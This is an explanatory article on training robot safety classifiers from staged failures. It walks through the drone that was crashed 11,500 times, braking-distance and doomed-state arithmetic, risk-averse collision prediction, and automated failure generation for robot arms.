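# Training robot safety classifiers on deliberately caused failures

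## What a safety classifier is and why it needs examples of failure

A robot safety classifier is a learned function that scores a state, a camera image or a proposed action as safe or unsafe. Engineers train it on recordings of a robot at work, then run it alongside the robot's control software so that dangerous commands can be stopped before they cause a collision, a fall or a spill. Training requires recordings of both successes and failures, but recordings of failures are scarce. One remedy is to record staged failures, which experimenters cause on purpose under controlled conditions.

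For example, a small drone might fly down an office corridor using one forward-facing camera. Its *policy* is the rule or network that chooses its next action from what it senses, in this case by turning an image into a command such as "forward" or "turn left". Each flight produces a *trajectory*, a time-ordered recording of what the drone sensed and did. A person or an automatic rule then labels moments of the trajectory. An image with ten metres of open corridor ahead is a *positive* (safe) *example*, and an image from the instant before the drone hits a closed door is a *negative* (unsafe) *example*. The classifier learns from many such labelled images to score new ones.

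The *safety filter* acts on the classifier's score, checking each proposed action and replacing it if it is judged unsafe. For example, if the policy commands "forward" and the classifier gives a low score, the filter substitutes "brake". *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of such methods, describes an ideal filter that overrides only those actions that would take the robot out of the region where it can still keep itself safe.

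Real classifiers make two kinds of error. If the drone's classifier scores a glass door as safe, that is a *missed failure*, and the drone hits the glass. If it scores a shadow on the carpet as unsafe, that is a *false alarm*, and the drone stops for nothing. Lowering one error rate usually raises the other, and the extreme cases are easy to build. A classifier that scores everything as unsafe never misses a failure, but the drone never takes off. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. (The statistical term "false positive" is best avoided here, since it can mean either error, depending on which class an author calls positive.)

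### Why expert demonstrations contain almost no negatives

Recordings of skilled operators contain few failures for a safety classifier to learn from. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) points out that people do not fly drones into obstacles they can avoid, so a log of their flights holds no negative examples. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for wheeled robots, whose expert drivers rarely come close to an obstacle. For robot arms, *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) observes that most datasets consist mostly of successes.

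This problem is more serious than an imbalance in the data. A policy that imitates the pilot makes small errors, and these take it to places the pilot never visited, such as a few inches from the wall. A safety classifier has to be right in those places, but the demonstrations contain no examples of them.

Suppose an engineer trains the drone's classifier on the pilot's flights anyway, with every image labelled safe. Ordinary training searches for a function that makes few errors on the data, and a function that returns "safe" for every possible image makes none. The data therefore provides no basis for choosing a function that distinguishes safe images from unsafe ones.

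*One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) surveys algorithms that learn from positive examples alone, typically by drawing a closed surface around them. One well-known variant finds the smallest sphere that encloses nearly all the safe data and rejects whatever falls outside. The drone would then treat any image unlike the pilot's images as unsafe. But the data constrain only one side of the boundary. A tight sphere sets off false alarms when the carpet or the time of day changes, while a loose one may include the view of a door at close range. The engineer can't tell from the positive examples which of these has happened.

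Even an engineer who trains a classifier only on safe recordings needs some failures to test it. With safe recordings alone, the engineer can count how many safe images the classifier accepts and how many it wrongly rejects. But as Khan and Madden note, estimating the share of unsafe images it wrongly accepts requires at least a limited number of unsafe examples. Some researchers scatter artificial outliers around the safe data as a substitute, but the experiments in the survey suggest that one such procedure is feasible for up to about 30 dimensions. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, a common input size for an image network, has more than 150,000 dimensions before any compression.

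Another way round the problem is to infer from a safe demonstration what the demonstrator was avoiding. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the expert takes a near-optimal route by a known measure, such as distance. If the pilot flies a long way round the middle of a hall when a straight line across it would have been shorter, the detour implies that something on that line was off limits. Their method samples many trajectories that are better by the same measure and treats each as unsafe somewhere along its length. It then searches for a set of forbidden regions that touches all of these trajectories and none of the demonstrated ones.

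This method produces negative examples without a crash, but it needs a model of how the robot moves, the cost function the expert was trying to minimise, and a bound on how far the expert fell short. Nobody has written down that cost function for a person steering by eye from a camera feed. The pilot may have taken a longer route out of habit rather than because the shorter one was unsafe.

### States that have failed and states that are doomed

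Collecting negative examples requires deciding which states count as negative. The *failure set* is the set of states in which the failure has already happened, such as a drone touching a wall. A drone outside this set can still be in a *doomed state*, one from which no available action can prevent the failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept to robotics under that name, defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows.

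The corridor makes the arithmetic simple. Let the drone fly at speed *v* towards the wall at a dead end, where there is no room to swerve, and let *a* be the strongest deceleration it can produce. Braking at full strength, it comes to rest after a time *v*/*a*. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the distance it covers is

*d* = (*v*/2) × (*v*/*a*) = *v*²/(2*a*).

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) derives the same expression by integrating the robot's speed until it stops. Because the expression squares the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

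Suppose the drone can decelerate at 4 m/s² and is one metre from the wall. At 2 m/s it needs 0.5 m to stop, so it can avoid the wall. At 3 m/s it needs 1.125 m, so even under full braking it hits the wall half a second later, still moving at 1 m/s. During that half second the drone is undamaged and still flying, but it can no longer avoid the collision.

Braking distance alone also underestimates how far a robot travels before it stops, because no robot reacts instantly. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes the rule that the protective distance for robots working near people has to account for reaction time, sensor uncertainty and braking. The table adds a 0.1-second delay between the image and the start of braking.

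| Speed | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | With 0.1 s delay | One metre from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.225 m | can stop |
| 2 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.70 m | can stop |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.78 m | 1.03 m | doomed because of the delay |
| 3 m/s | 1.125 m | 1.425 m | doomed |
| 4 m/s | 2.00 m | 2.40 m | doomed |

LaValle (2020) notes in *The region of inevitable collision* that the doomed states and the failure set are approximately the same at low speeds, but that the doomed region grows dramatically as speed rises. He also gives an example that no braking formula covers, in which a small plane flies into a cave made up of a complicated network of corridors. Once the plane is inside, there may be no action that avoids a collision, however far away the nearest wall is. If so, the states from which the plane can no longer avoid entering the cave are also doomed.

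Other failures have no convenient formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. The failure set, meaning the states with sweets on the table, is easy to recognise in a photograph. But if the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweet has landed, even if the arm then slows down. The researchers trained a classifier on safe and unsafe observations to recognise the failure set, then used it to compute the states from which a spill is unavoidable.

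If the only negatives are images of a drone in contact with a wall, the classifier may learn the failure set perfectly and still be useless to a filter, which would brake only on impact. The negatives must also include images from the moments before contact. A single image can't show whether the drone can still stop in time, because the view from one metre away is much the same at 1 m/s and at 3 m/s. Either the classifier needs the speed as an input, or the labels must be cautious enough for the fastest flight the drone will make. A recorded crash is useful because it shows the whole sequence, from open corridor to the last metre to contact, with the time of impact known.

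### Three sources of negatives

Staged failures are the most direct source of examples. Experimenters decide where and how often the robot fails, and can protect it and its surroundings beforehand. Gandhi and colleagues crashed a drone 11,500 times to collect such examples.

Failures also happen by accident during ordinary work, and researchers can keep the recordings. Wang and colleagues ran a competent navigation policy in simulation and stored the attempts that ended in collision separately from those that reached the goal, ending up with nine successful samples for every one from a collision. Pacaud and colleagues ran an existing policy on a real arm across 16 tasks and labelled the outcomes by hand. Accidental failures are realistic, but they accumulate slowly when the policy is good. They also reflect that policy's particular weaknesses, which is why Gandhi and colleagues decided against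 collecting crashes from a drone steered by an existing mapping system.

The remaining option is to synthesise failures by editing or generating data. In the simplest edit, Pacaud and colleagues keep the video of a real successful action but change its written instruction, so that the robot appears to have done the wrong thing. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) alters the actions, for example by making the gripper close late or too weakly, and generates the resulting video with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, transplant the motion from a recorded failure into the scene of a recorded success. Their detector found 28 of 36 real failure events when trained only on real recordings and 33 when 75 generated clips were added, though they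 call the comparison preliminary. Synthesising failures does not put hardware at risk, but a generated clip can show something that would not have happened, so the latter two methods check and filter their output.

Collecting failures does not guarantee that training will use them well. Wang and colleagues trained several navigation policies and counted collisions across three simulated rooms. A policy that purely imitated successes collided in 13.11% of runs. A learning method that also estimates how good each situation is, given the same successes, collided in 12.33%. When they added the collision data without distinguishing it from the successes, the rate rose to 14.80%, worse than with no failures at all. The rate fell, to 10.89%, only when they used the collisions to estimate how good a situation is and kept them out of what the policy imitates. This improvement is modest compared with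 the reported spread of 3.66 points for pure imitation, so its exact size is doubtful. The reason for the separation is still sound, because a crash shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. A safety classifier has this separation built in, since it judges actions and does not propose them.

### Unsafe is not the same as unsuccessful

The practice of letting robots generate their own negatives comes from work on grasping around 2016. It was called self-supervised learning, meaning that the robot's own sensors supply the labels. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot grab at objects on a cluttered table for 700 hours. After each attempt the arm lifted, and the force sensor in the gripper showed whether it was holding anything. Of 50,567 attempts, 44,301 were negatives. Human labels could not have supplied these, because an object can be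 grasped in many ways and a spot that nobody has marked as a good place to grip may still be one.

The resulting network is a classifier of task success. It learns from negatives just as a safety classifier does, but a missed grasp harms nothing, and the robot can try again. Task success and safety don't always coincide. A drone that hovers in the corridor until its battery runs low has failed at its task without endangering anyone, while one that clips a passer-by on its way to the far end has completed its task unsafely. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by counting timeouts separately from collisions. Their imitation policy failed to reach the goal in 17.78% of runs, and in about a quarter of those it ran out of time without hitting anything. A classifier trained only on success and failure would give timeouts and collisions the same label, and a filter built on it would learn to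 intervene when the robot was merely slow.

Some events, like the spilled sweets, belong to both categories. Much of the recent work on failure detection in robot arms, including that of Pacaud and colleagues and of Santhosh and colleagues, is mainly about task failure. Its methods for producing and labelling negatives carry over to safety, but its accuracy figures don't necessarily. Negatives were easy to collect in grasping, where only about 8% of the random attempts succeeded, whereas for a drone every negative is a collision that someone has to be willing to pay for.

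## A complete example: the drone that was crashed 11,500 times

Gandhi and colleagues presented their crash experiment at IROS, a robotics conference, in September 2017. They wanted a cheap drone with a single forward-facing camera to fly through cluttered buildings without hitting anything. They considered training it on flights by human pilots, but those datasets are small and contain no collisions. They also considered a simulator, which can produce any number of collisions, but its images differ from real ones. Sadeghi and Levine had recently trained a drone entirely in simulation and flown it in real buildings without retraining. Gandhi and colleagues objected that those test sites were mostly empty corridors, where a drone can steer by the converging lines of the walls and floor, lines that a simulator can also reproduce. They expected the difference between simulated and real images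 to matter far more among furniture, so they collected their collisions in real rooms.

### Collecting the crashes

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby model that people often fly outdoors because its control is imprecise. Its camera sends 30 images a second, its accelerometer registers sudden changes in motion, and a protective hull keeps the rotors from touching whatever the drone hits. The researchers attached a second camera to help the drone locate itself during collection, and they installed no equipment in the rooms. Collection ran as a loop:

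1. The researchers place the drone at a random spot, and it takes off.
2. The control program picks a random direction and flies the drone straight ahead until it hits something.
3. The drone flies back to where it took off.
4. The program picks a new direction and repeats the process, until a crash from which the drone can't recover.

Without the return flight, somebody would have to fetch the drone after every collision. The drone's motion sensors were too inaccurate for it to retrace its path, so the researchers used PTAM (Parallel Tracking and Mapping), a program that estimates a camera's position from its images. The control program compares this estimate with the take-off point and keeps correcting the drone's position until the error falls below a set limit. After a fixed number of crashes, the researchers moved on to another environment.

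Gandhi and colleagues recorded 11,500 collisions in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flying, an average of 575 per environment and one every 12.5 seconds. The battery lasts about five minutes in flight, so 40 hours would take about 480 charges, with about 24 crashes per charge. Ackerman points out in *Drone Uses AI and 11,500 Crashes to Learn How to Fly*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that somebody had to change those batteries and occasionally the hull. Gandhi and colleagues considered the cost of wrecking a hull negligible.

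The researchers flew the drone in random straight lines rather than steering it into obstacles by hand, because human intuition about what to hit would have strongly biased the data. A person might, for example, aim at chairs and doors but rarely at a blank wall. Random straight flights avoid this bias, but they are more likely to hit objects that span a wider angle from the starting point, so walls and large furniture account for most of the crashes and a chair leg for very few.

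A second round of collection partly addresses this. The researchers trained a first classifier on the random crashes, let it fly the drone, and recorded the new collisions. A drone flown this way avoids the obstacles its classifier already recognises, so it crashes only where the classifier is wrong. Machine-learning researchers call such cases *hard negatives*, and the search for them hard negative mining. Earlier work on grasping and object detection found that training on them improves performance. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how many of the 11,500 crashes came from this second round, or how much better the drone flew after it.

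### From recordings to a classifier

The accelerometer shows the moment of impact, and a program cuts each trajectory off there. It then labels the first *N*₊ images as positive and the last *N*₋ as negative, and discards the rest, so nobody has to look at the images. The researchers don't give values for the two numbers. If both were 60, for example, then at 30 images a second the positives would cover the first two seconds of a 10-second flight and the negatives the last two, and the program would discard the middle six.

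Discarding the middle images avoids labels that are hard to defend, since an image from three metres away is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. But the classifier then never trains on the intermediate distances, where a drone has to start deciding whether to turn. *Collision Replay* (Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey, 2021) later replaced this near/far division with labels that count the steps left before the collision.

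Every flight contributes images to both classes, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on differences between locations. If the positives came from a pilot's flights in one building and the negatives from crashes in another, a network could separate them by the colour of the carpet. During a single flight, the carpet and lighting stay much the same, while the distance to the obstacle changes systematically.

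The classifier itself was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The researchers started from a version that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the crash data did not have to teach it to recognise edges and textures from nothing. They gave it a new final layer with two outputs, *z*₁ for "safe to fly straight on" and *z*₀ for "unsafe". A standard function called softmax turns these into a probability:

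*P*(safe) = e^*z*₁ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₀).

Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the network returns *P*(safe) = 0.9 for an image from just before a crash, it gives the correct label, "unsafe", a probability of 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If it returns *P*(safe) = 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22.

### Steering with a classifier that only judges "straight on"

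The finished classifier takes one image and estimates whether it is safe to keep flying straight ahead. It has no output for turning, so Gandhi and colleagues steered the drone by running the classifier three times on each camera image: on a crop from the left side, on the whole image, and on a crop from the right side. The classifier treats each crop as the view ahead, so if it rates the left crop as safe, turning left is probably a good idea.

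Call the three results *P*(L), *P*(S) and *P*(R), for left, straight and right. The rule compares *P*(S) with a threshold *α*:

- If *P*(S) is above *α*, the drone flies forward at a fixed speed and turns at a rate proportional to *P*(R) − *P*(L). A positive difference turns it right, and a negative one turns it left.
- Otherwise the drone stops moving forward and rotates towards whichever side has the higher probability. It keeps rotating, scoring only the whole image, until *P*(S) reaches *α* again.

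For example, let *α* be 0.6, and let the drone be flying down a corridor slightly too close to the left wall. The classifier returns *P*(L) = 0.35, *P*(S) = 0.80 and *P*(R) = 0.75. Since 0.80 is above the threshold, the drone keeps going. The difference between right and left is 0.40, so if the proportionality constant is 30 degrees per second, it turns right at 12 degrees per second while it flies. A few seconds later it approaches the closed end of the corridor, and the values fall to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15. Now *P*(S) is below the threshold, so the drone stops and begins to rotate right, because 0.15 is more than 0.10. Successive images might give *P*(S) = 0.22, 0.31 and 0.48 as it turns, and then 0.72 once it faces back down the corridor, at which point it flies forward again. (All of these numbers are invented.)

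The same network therefore serves as both the policy and the safety filter. The drone flies forward by default, unless the classifier predicts that this is unsafe. The rule keeps the drone moving through free space but doesn't steer it toward a destination, and the researchers judged it by how far the drone flew.

### Results in six test environments

Gandhi and colleagues compared their drone with three alternatives. The simplest was to fly in a straight line, in the best direction the researchers could choose. The second used an existing network that estimates the distance to everything in a single image. According to Gandhi's master's thesis, *Self-Supervised Robot Learning* (2019), this method used the same three crops and chose its direction from the average distance in each. In the third, human participants who had taken a practice flight steered with a joystick, seeing only the drone's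 camera image.

The researchers tested each method five times in each environment, from different starting positions. The table gives the average distance in metres that the drone flew before a collision. They also ended a flight if the drone began circling, so that circling would not add to the distance.

| Environment | Straight line | Depth network | Crash-trained classifier | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
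| Corridor with glass doors | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Newell Simon Hall, 4th floor (seen in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Newell Simon Hall, entrance (seen in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Wean Hall | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The drone flew further with the classifier than with the depth network in all six tests, from 1.9 times as far in Wean Hall to 9 times as far at the glass doors. With the classifier, it also flew further than it did with the human participants in the two hallway tests, but it covered between about a third and a half of their distance in the other four.

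The hallway is a dead-end corridor two metres wide. The drone has to stay near the middle, turn round at the end and fly back. The classifier kept the drone in the air there for an average of 210 seconds, against 141 seconds for the participants. With chairs added, some gaps were less than a metre wide, and the researchers think people found it hard to steer through them from the camera image alone. In Wean Hall, where short straight stretches meet at right angles, the drone flew only 22.4 metres under the classifier's control.

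The glass doors are the best argument for learning from contact. A depth network tends to estimate the distance to whatever is behind the glass, and depth sensors are also unreliable on transparent surfaces. A collision produces a correct label even when the obstacle is almost invisible, because the accelerometer registers the impact. The drone had hit glass during training, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned features that reveal it. They make a similar argument about blank walls, where depth estimates are also poor. They did not test either explanation, for instance by removing the glass collisions from the training data and flying again.

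All of these flights were slow. Dividing distance by time gives average speeds of 0.43 to 0.55 m/s for the classifier. At 0.5 m/s, a drone that can brake at 4 m/s² needs about three centimetres to stop, so it is hardly ever in a doomed state before it touches something. This helps explain why a classifier that sees one image and no speed information could work. The participants flew somewhat faster in every environment, which may have contributed to their collisions in the hallways.

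### How much the crashes contributed

The results are good evidence that the complete system works. If the classifier and the depth network were equally good, the classifier would do better in all six environments only about once in 64 tries. The comparison with people is much less certain. The researchers report averages over only five flights, without any measure of spread, and the distance to a crash varies a lot. If we roughly assume that a collision is equally likely in every metre flown, the standard deviation of that distance equals its mean, and an average over five flights has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 45% of its value. The hallway result would then be 115 ± 52 metres for the classifier and 96 ± 43 metres for people, which doesn't show that either is better. Some of the longer flights may also have ended because the five-minute battery ran out, which would make the averages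 a poorer measure of how well each avoided collisions.

During training, the drone had crashed in two of the six environments, both in Newell Simon Hall. Familiarity does not seem to explain the results, since the classifier's longest flights were in the hallway, which was new to it. But the four new environments cover only three floor plans, because the hallway was used twice, once with chairs. That is a small sample of the buildings where someone might want to fly a drone.

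The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the experiments varies the crash data, which Gandhi and colleagues conclude is "crucial" for learning to navigate. They could have kept the steering rule the same and trained the same network on 1,000 crashes and on 5,000, on the random crashes without the second round, or on flights that stop just short of the obstacle. The thesis, two years later, has the same results table and adds no such experiment. When the work first appeared, Ackerman wrote that he was not sure whether a drone learns better by crashing than it does without crashes. He thought the clear advantage was convenience, since a drone that is allowed to crash can collect and label its own data.

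The comparison with the depth network can't isolate the effect of the crashes either, because the two systems differ in other ways. The crash-trained network learned from images taken by this type of drone, including some from two of the test environments, while the depth network was trained on images from elsewhere. Averaging the depth over a whole crop may also have hurt the depth network's performance. A chair close to the drone takes up a small part of the image, so it barely changes the average even when the drone is about to hit it.

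Later research shows that the steering rule can work with a classifier trained without any crashes. For *DroNet*, Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) mounted a camera on the handlebars of a bicycle and rode towards cars, pedestrians, plants and building sites, stopping very close to them. They recorded about 32,000 images in 137 sequences and labelled them by hand, marking images taken far from an obstacle as safe and those taken near one as collisions. They then trained a collision classifier on these images and used it to fly a drone with the rule from Gandhi and colleagues. This served as a baseline for their own system, which also predicts a steering angle.

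In an indoor corridor, the drone flew an average of 31 metres with the borrowed rule, 27 metres with the researchers' own system and 5 metres when flying straight. The classifier's training images all came from city streets, and none showed a collision. The result shows that the rule can get a drone down a corridor when the negatives are close approaches without contact. It doesn't show that near misses are as good as crashes, because the corridor, the drone and the network all differed from those of 2017.

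In the same tests, the rule did worse than the system with a predicted steering angle on three outdoor routes, averaging 38, 42 and 75 metres against 52, 68 and 245. When the drone flew the first route at a height of five metres, the rule covered 18 metres, less than the 23 metres covered by flying straight. Loquercio and colleagues observed that the rule often had trouble at intersections and in open spaces, where the drone's flight became shaky. This is probably because several directions look equally safe there, so small changes in the scores keep changing the turn. The same problem may explain the poor result in Wean Hall, which has right-angled junctions, though Gandhi and colleagues don't analyse those flights.

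A drone can also label its images automatically without hitting anything. A dataset hosted by Imperial College London, which Kouris and Bouganis described in a 2018 paper, comes from a drone with three pairs of ultrasonic and infrared distance sensors, pointing left, ahead and right. The drone flies straight until the forward sensors detect an obstacle at its minimum stopping distance, then turns towards free space and sets off again. The published corridor recordings contain 288 flights and about 54,600 images, each labelled with the measured distance in all three directions. These labels are more detailed than "near" and "far", but they are limited by the sensors' accuracy, whereas a crash also labels an obstacle that distance sensors missed.

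Drone navigation has since moved largely towards simulation because, according to *GaussFly* (2026), collecting large real-world datasets is too laborious and too risky for aircraft. *Skytopia* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a single-camera policy on 32.5 million simulated images from 3D reconstructions of 94 real places, then flew it on a physical drone without further training. In places absent from its training data, the policy succeeded in 55% of flights towards given coordinates, 56.7% of flights towards a place shown in a photograph, and 41.7% of flights with no set goal.

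## Causing failures on real robots at a bearable cost

Gandhi and colleagues could crash their drone 11,500 times because it was a hobby model in a cheap protective hull. With most other robots, failures do more damage or take more work to clean up. A delivery robot that drives into a parked bicycle may damage both, and after an arm knocks over a pan of water, someone has to mop up before the next attempt. Before recording failures on such robots, an engineer has to decide which failures to cause, how to limit the damage, how to return the robot to its starting position, how to vary the failures, and how long to keep recording after something goes wrong.

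### Which failures to cause

Staging a failure can cause damage, and people have to spend time supervising it and restoring the scene afterwards. A failure can be minor in one of these respects and serious in another. The sweets that Nakamura and colleagues had their robot arm spill cost almost nothing, but someone has to pick them up. A fall down a staircase is easy to arrange but could destroy a walking robot on the first attempt.

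An engineer who stages only the cheapest failures will train a classifier that recognizes only those. Even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a single trained policy that had to put a square object on a peg. In different attempts, the square slipped out of the gripper early, slipped out late, ended up tilted on the peg, or was never picked up. They argue that collecting and annotating a comprehensive set of failures is often slow, expensive "and even infeasible", and they built a detector that learns from successes alone. An engineer who wants failures in the training data can't record all of them, so it makes sense to start with those that would do the most harm in use, and to look for the least damaging way to produce each.

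### Colliding slowly

Deliberate collisions usually do the least damage at low speed. A moving robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a robot that hits a wall at 0.4 m/s has a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1.6 m/s. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that makes a robot move slowly in unfamiliar surroundings, where it may collide gently, and speed up only where its collision predictions have become reliable. The robot slows down because of the cost function its controller minimises, so nobody has to set a speed limit for each place by hand.

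The method relies on a neural network that takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of commands, such as "fly forward at 1 m/s for the next 1.5 seconds". The network returns a number *f*, and the logistic function

*L*(*y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*y*)

turns this into the probability of a collision at some point during the plan. An output of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and an output of −4 means 0.018. To train the network, the researchers cut the robot's past trajectories into pieces as long as a plan and label each piece by whether it contains a collision.

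A single network returns a confident number even for an image unlike anything in its training data. Kahn and colleagues therefore combine two techniques that show how much the answer depends on the particular recordings and network:

- In *bootstrapping*, they draw several new datasets from the original one, each of the same size. They draw with replacement, so some recordings appear twice in a new dataset and others not at all. They then train a separate network on each dataset. The networks tend to agree about situations that are common in the recordings and disagree about rare ones.
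- In *dropout*, they switch off a random selection of a network's units each time they run it. Repeated runs on the same image then give slightly different outputs, which adds variation at little computing cost. This helps on a real robot, where the researchers could run only five networks fast enough, compared with 50 in simulation.

Together these give many values of *f* for the same image and plan, with a mean E[*f*] and a variance Var[*f*]. The risk-averse estimate of the collision probability is

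*P*~risk~ = *L*(E[*f*] + *λ*·√Var[*f*]),

where the researchers choose *λ* to set how cautious the robot should be. If *λ* is zero, disagreement between the networks has no effect. The controller then adds up the cost of each plan as

cost = task cost + *P*~risk~ × *c* × *v*²,

where *v* is the speed and *c* is the weight given to collisions. At every step it calculates this cost for a fixed set of plans, picks the cheapest, carries out the first command and starts again. For the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the set contained 190 straight lines at various angles and speeds.

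A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the robot slows down where the networks disagree. Suppose a drone should fly at 1.6 m/s, its task cost is (1.6 − *v*)², *λ* is 2 and *c* is 5. If the collision probability is the same at every speed, setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives the cheapest speed:

*v* = 1.6 / (1 + 5*P*~risk~).

| | Familiar corridor | Unfamiliar room |
|---|---|---|
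| Outputs of five networks | −4.3, −4.1, −4.0, −3.9, −3.7 | −7, −5, −4, −3, −1 |
| Mean | −4 | −4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 2 |
| Risk-averse estimate | *L*(−3.6) = 0.027 | *L*(0) = 0.50 |
| Cheapest speed | 1.41 m/s | 0.46 m/s |

The average prediction is the same in both places, so a controller that ignored the disagreement between the networks would fly at 1.47 m/s in both. With the risk-averse estimate, the drone enters the unfamiliar room at 0.46 m/s, so a collision there would have about a tenth of the energy. The recordings from that room then go into the training data. If the networks all then predict that the room is safe, the drone will fly faster there next time.

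Adding the safety margin before applying the logistic function matters because the function squeezes all large negative outputs towards zero, which hides how far apart they are. Adding two standard deviations afterwards, to the average of the five probabilities, would give 0.27 for the unfamiliar room instead of 0.50.

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past a pillar at 0.5 m/s. With *λ* at zero, the drone approached the target speed but had high-speed collisions while it learned. Raising *λ* slowed both the collisions and the learning. To check whether the networks' disagreement carried useful information or merely made the drone fly more cautiously, the researchers replaced the disagreement term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make training safer, while a constant of 100 did but greatly reduced performance. Raising the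 collision weight *c* did not help either. In this simple setting, at least, the controller used the disagreement to determine where to slow down.

The physical quadrotor was a Parrot Bebop 2 that had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s, using greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Each experiment began with six flights by a human pilot, including two crashes, followed by five rounds of flying and retraining. The researchers ran each experiment five times. With *λ* at 2, the drone had "substantially fewer" collisions than with *λ* at 0, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach the target speed and performed worse in the end. Many of the recorded collisions were not actual crashes, because a pilot took over when a crash was imminent and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision.

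The same researchers let a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car collide at full speed. Switches on its front registered each impact, so nobody had to label the recordings. The car's target speed was 1.2 m/s, and it drove for about 15 minutes in each experiment. With *λ* at 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with *λ* at zero, while driving at comparable speeds. The researchers ran only two experiments for each setting, so this difference may be due to chance. After training, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs, but they still collided far too often for a robot that works near people or fragile objects.

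Slow collisions also leave a gap in the training data. The quadrotor's plans covered 1.5 seconds, in which it travels 0.6 metres at 0.4 m/s and 2.4 metres at 1.6 m/s. An image of a wall two metres away is therefore labelled safe in slow flight and a collision in fast flight. Recordings of slow flight contain no collisions from that distance, so the first fast flights depend on the network extrapolating correctly from the planned speed. If the uncertainty estimates are good, the drone should speed up in stages, with each stage supplying data for the next. Kahn and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates that are too low may lead to a catastrophic crash, while estimates that are too high keep the robot slow indefinitely. They suggest that overestimates may partly explain the quadrotor's disappointing final speed.

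### Resetting the robot

After each of these runs, someone put the quadrotor or the car back in a starting position. A run with the car lasted at most five seconds, so 15 minutes of driving required at least 180 resets. The researchers reset the quadrotor to keep their comparison fair, and they point out that a drone could in principle keep flying around the room and collecting data.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations*, automated the reset for a robot arm. The arm had to move through coloured regions on a tabletop in the right order, and skipping a region counted as a failure. The researchers recorded 20 correct demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand. A program then replayed them with random disturbances and moved the arm back to a starting position after each attempt. The program also labelled each attempt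 automatically, using the coordinates of the regions. The arm produced 2,000 labelled trajectories in two hours without supervision.

Xu and colleagues cite this number of trajectories as a sign that the approach is hard to scale, but two hours of unattended work doesn't seem like much. The more serious limit is that the reset was easy only because the arm never moved anything on the table. When Wang, Wang and colleagues had an arm carry marbles from one bowl to another in a spoon, they found an automatic reset difficult to design, so people guided the arm through various failures by hand. The lead author also mentioned the need for a reset mechanism in an interview for Tech Briefs' *Giving Household Robots Common Sense*.

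Failures that people demonstrate by hand show the classifier what an empty spoon looks like. But they reflect how people expect the robot to fail, and the arm may fail in ways that nobody thought to demonstrate. Gandhi and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of bias by flying their drone in random directions.

### Varying the failures

Repeating the same failure a thousand times teaches a classifier little. Wang, Wang and colleagues vary failures by disturbing demonstrations that originally succeeded. For example, suppose a person has shown the robot how to pick up a square nut and put it on a peg. The program disturbs the replay in one of two ways:

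- It picks two points *X* and *Y* on the recorded path and a random third point *Z* somewhere else. Instead of moving from *X* to *Y* as recorded, the arm goes from *X* to *Z* and then from *Z* to *Y*.
- It opens or closes the gripper at a random moment and otherwise follows the recorded path.

A detour may make the gripper miss the nut, or the arm may return to the path in time to grasp it. Opening the gripper halfway to the peg drops the nut. Replays that still succeed are also useful, because they show which deviations are harmless and provide positive examples that a skilled demonstrator would rarely produce. In a simulated navigation task, the researchers' classifier failed to find precise boundaries between regions when its training data included no disturbed replays.

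Random disturbances waste many attempts on cases the classifier already gets right. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest disturbing the replays only where the classifier is uncertain. The risk-averse controller, by contrast, makes the robot more cautious in uncertain situations. The two ideas can work together if the robot visits these situations slowly. Kahn and colleagues likewise propose combining their method with exploration that is optimistic but still cautious. On a physical arm, the program also has to restrict the random point *Z*, or it may command the arm to move through the table.

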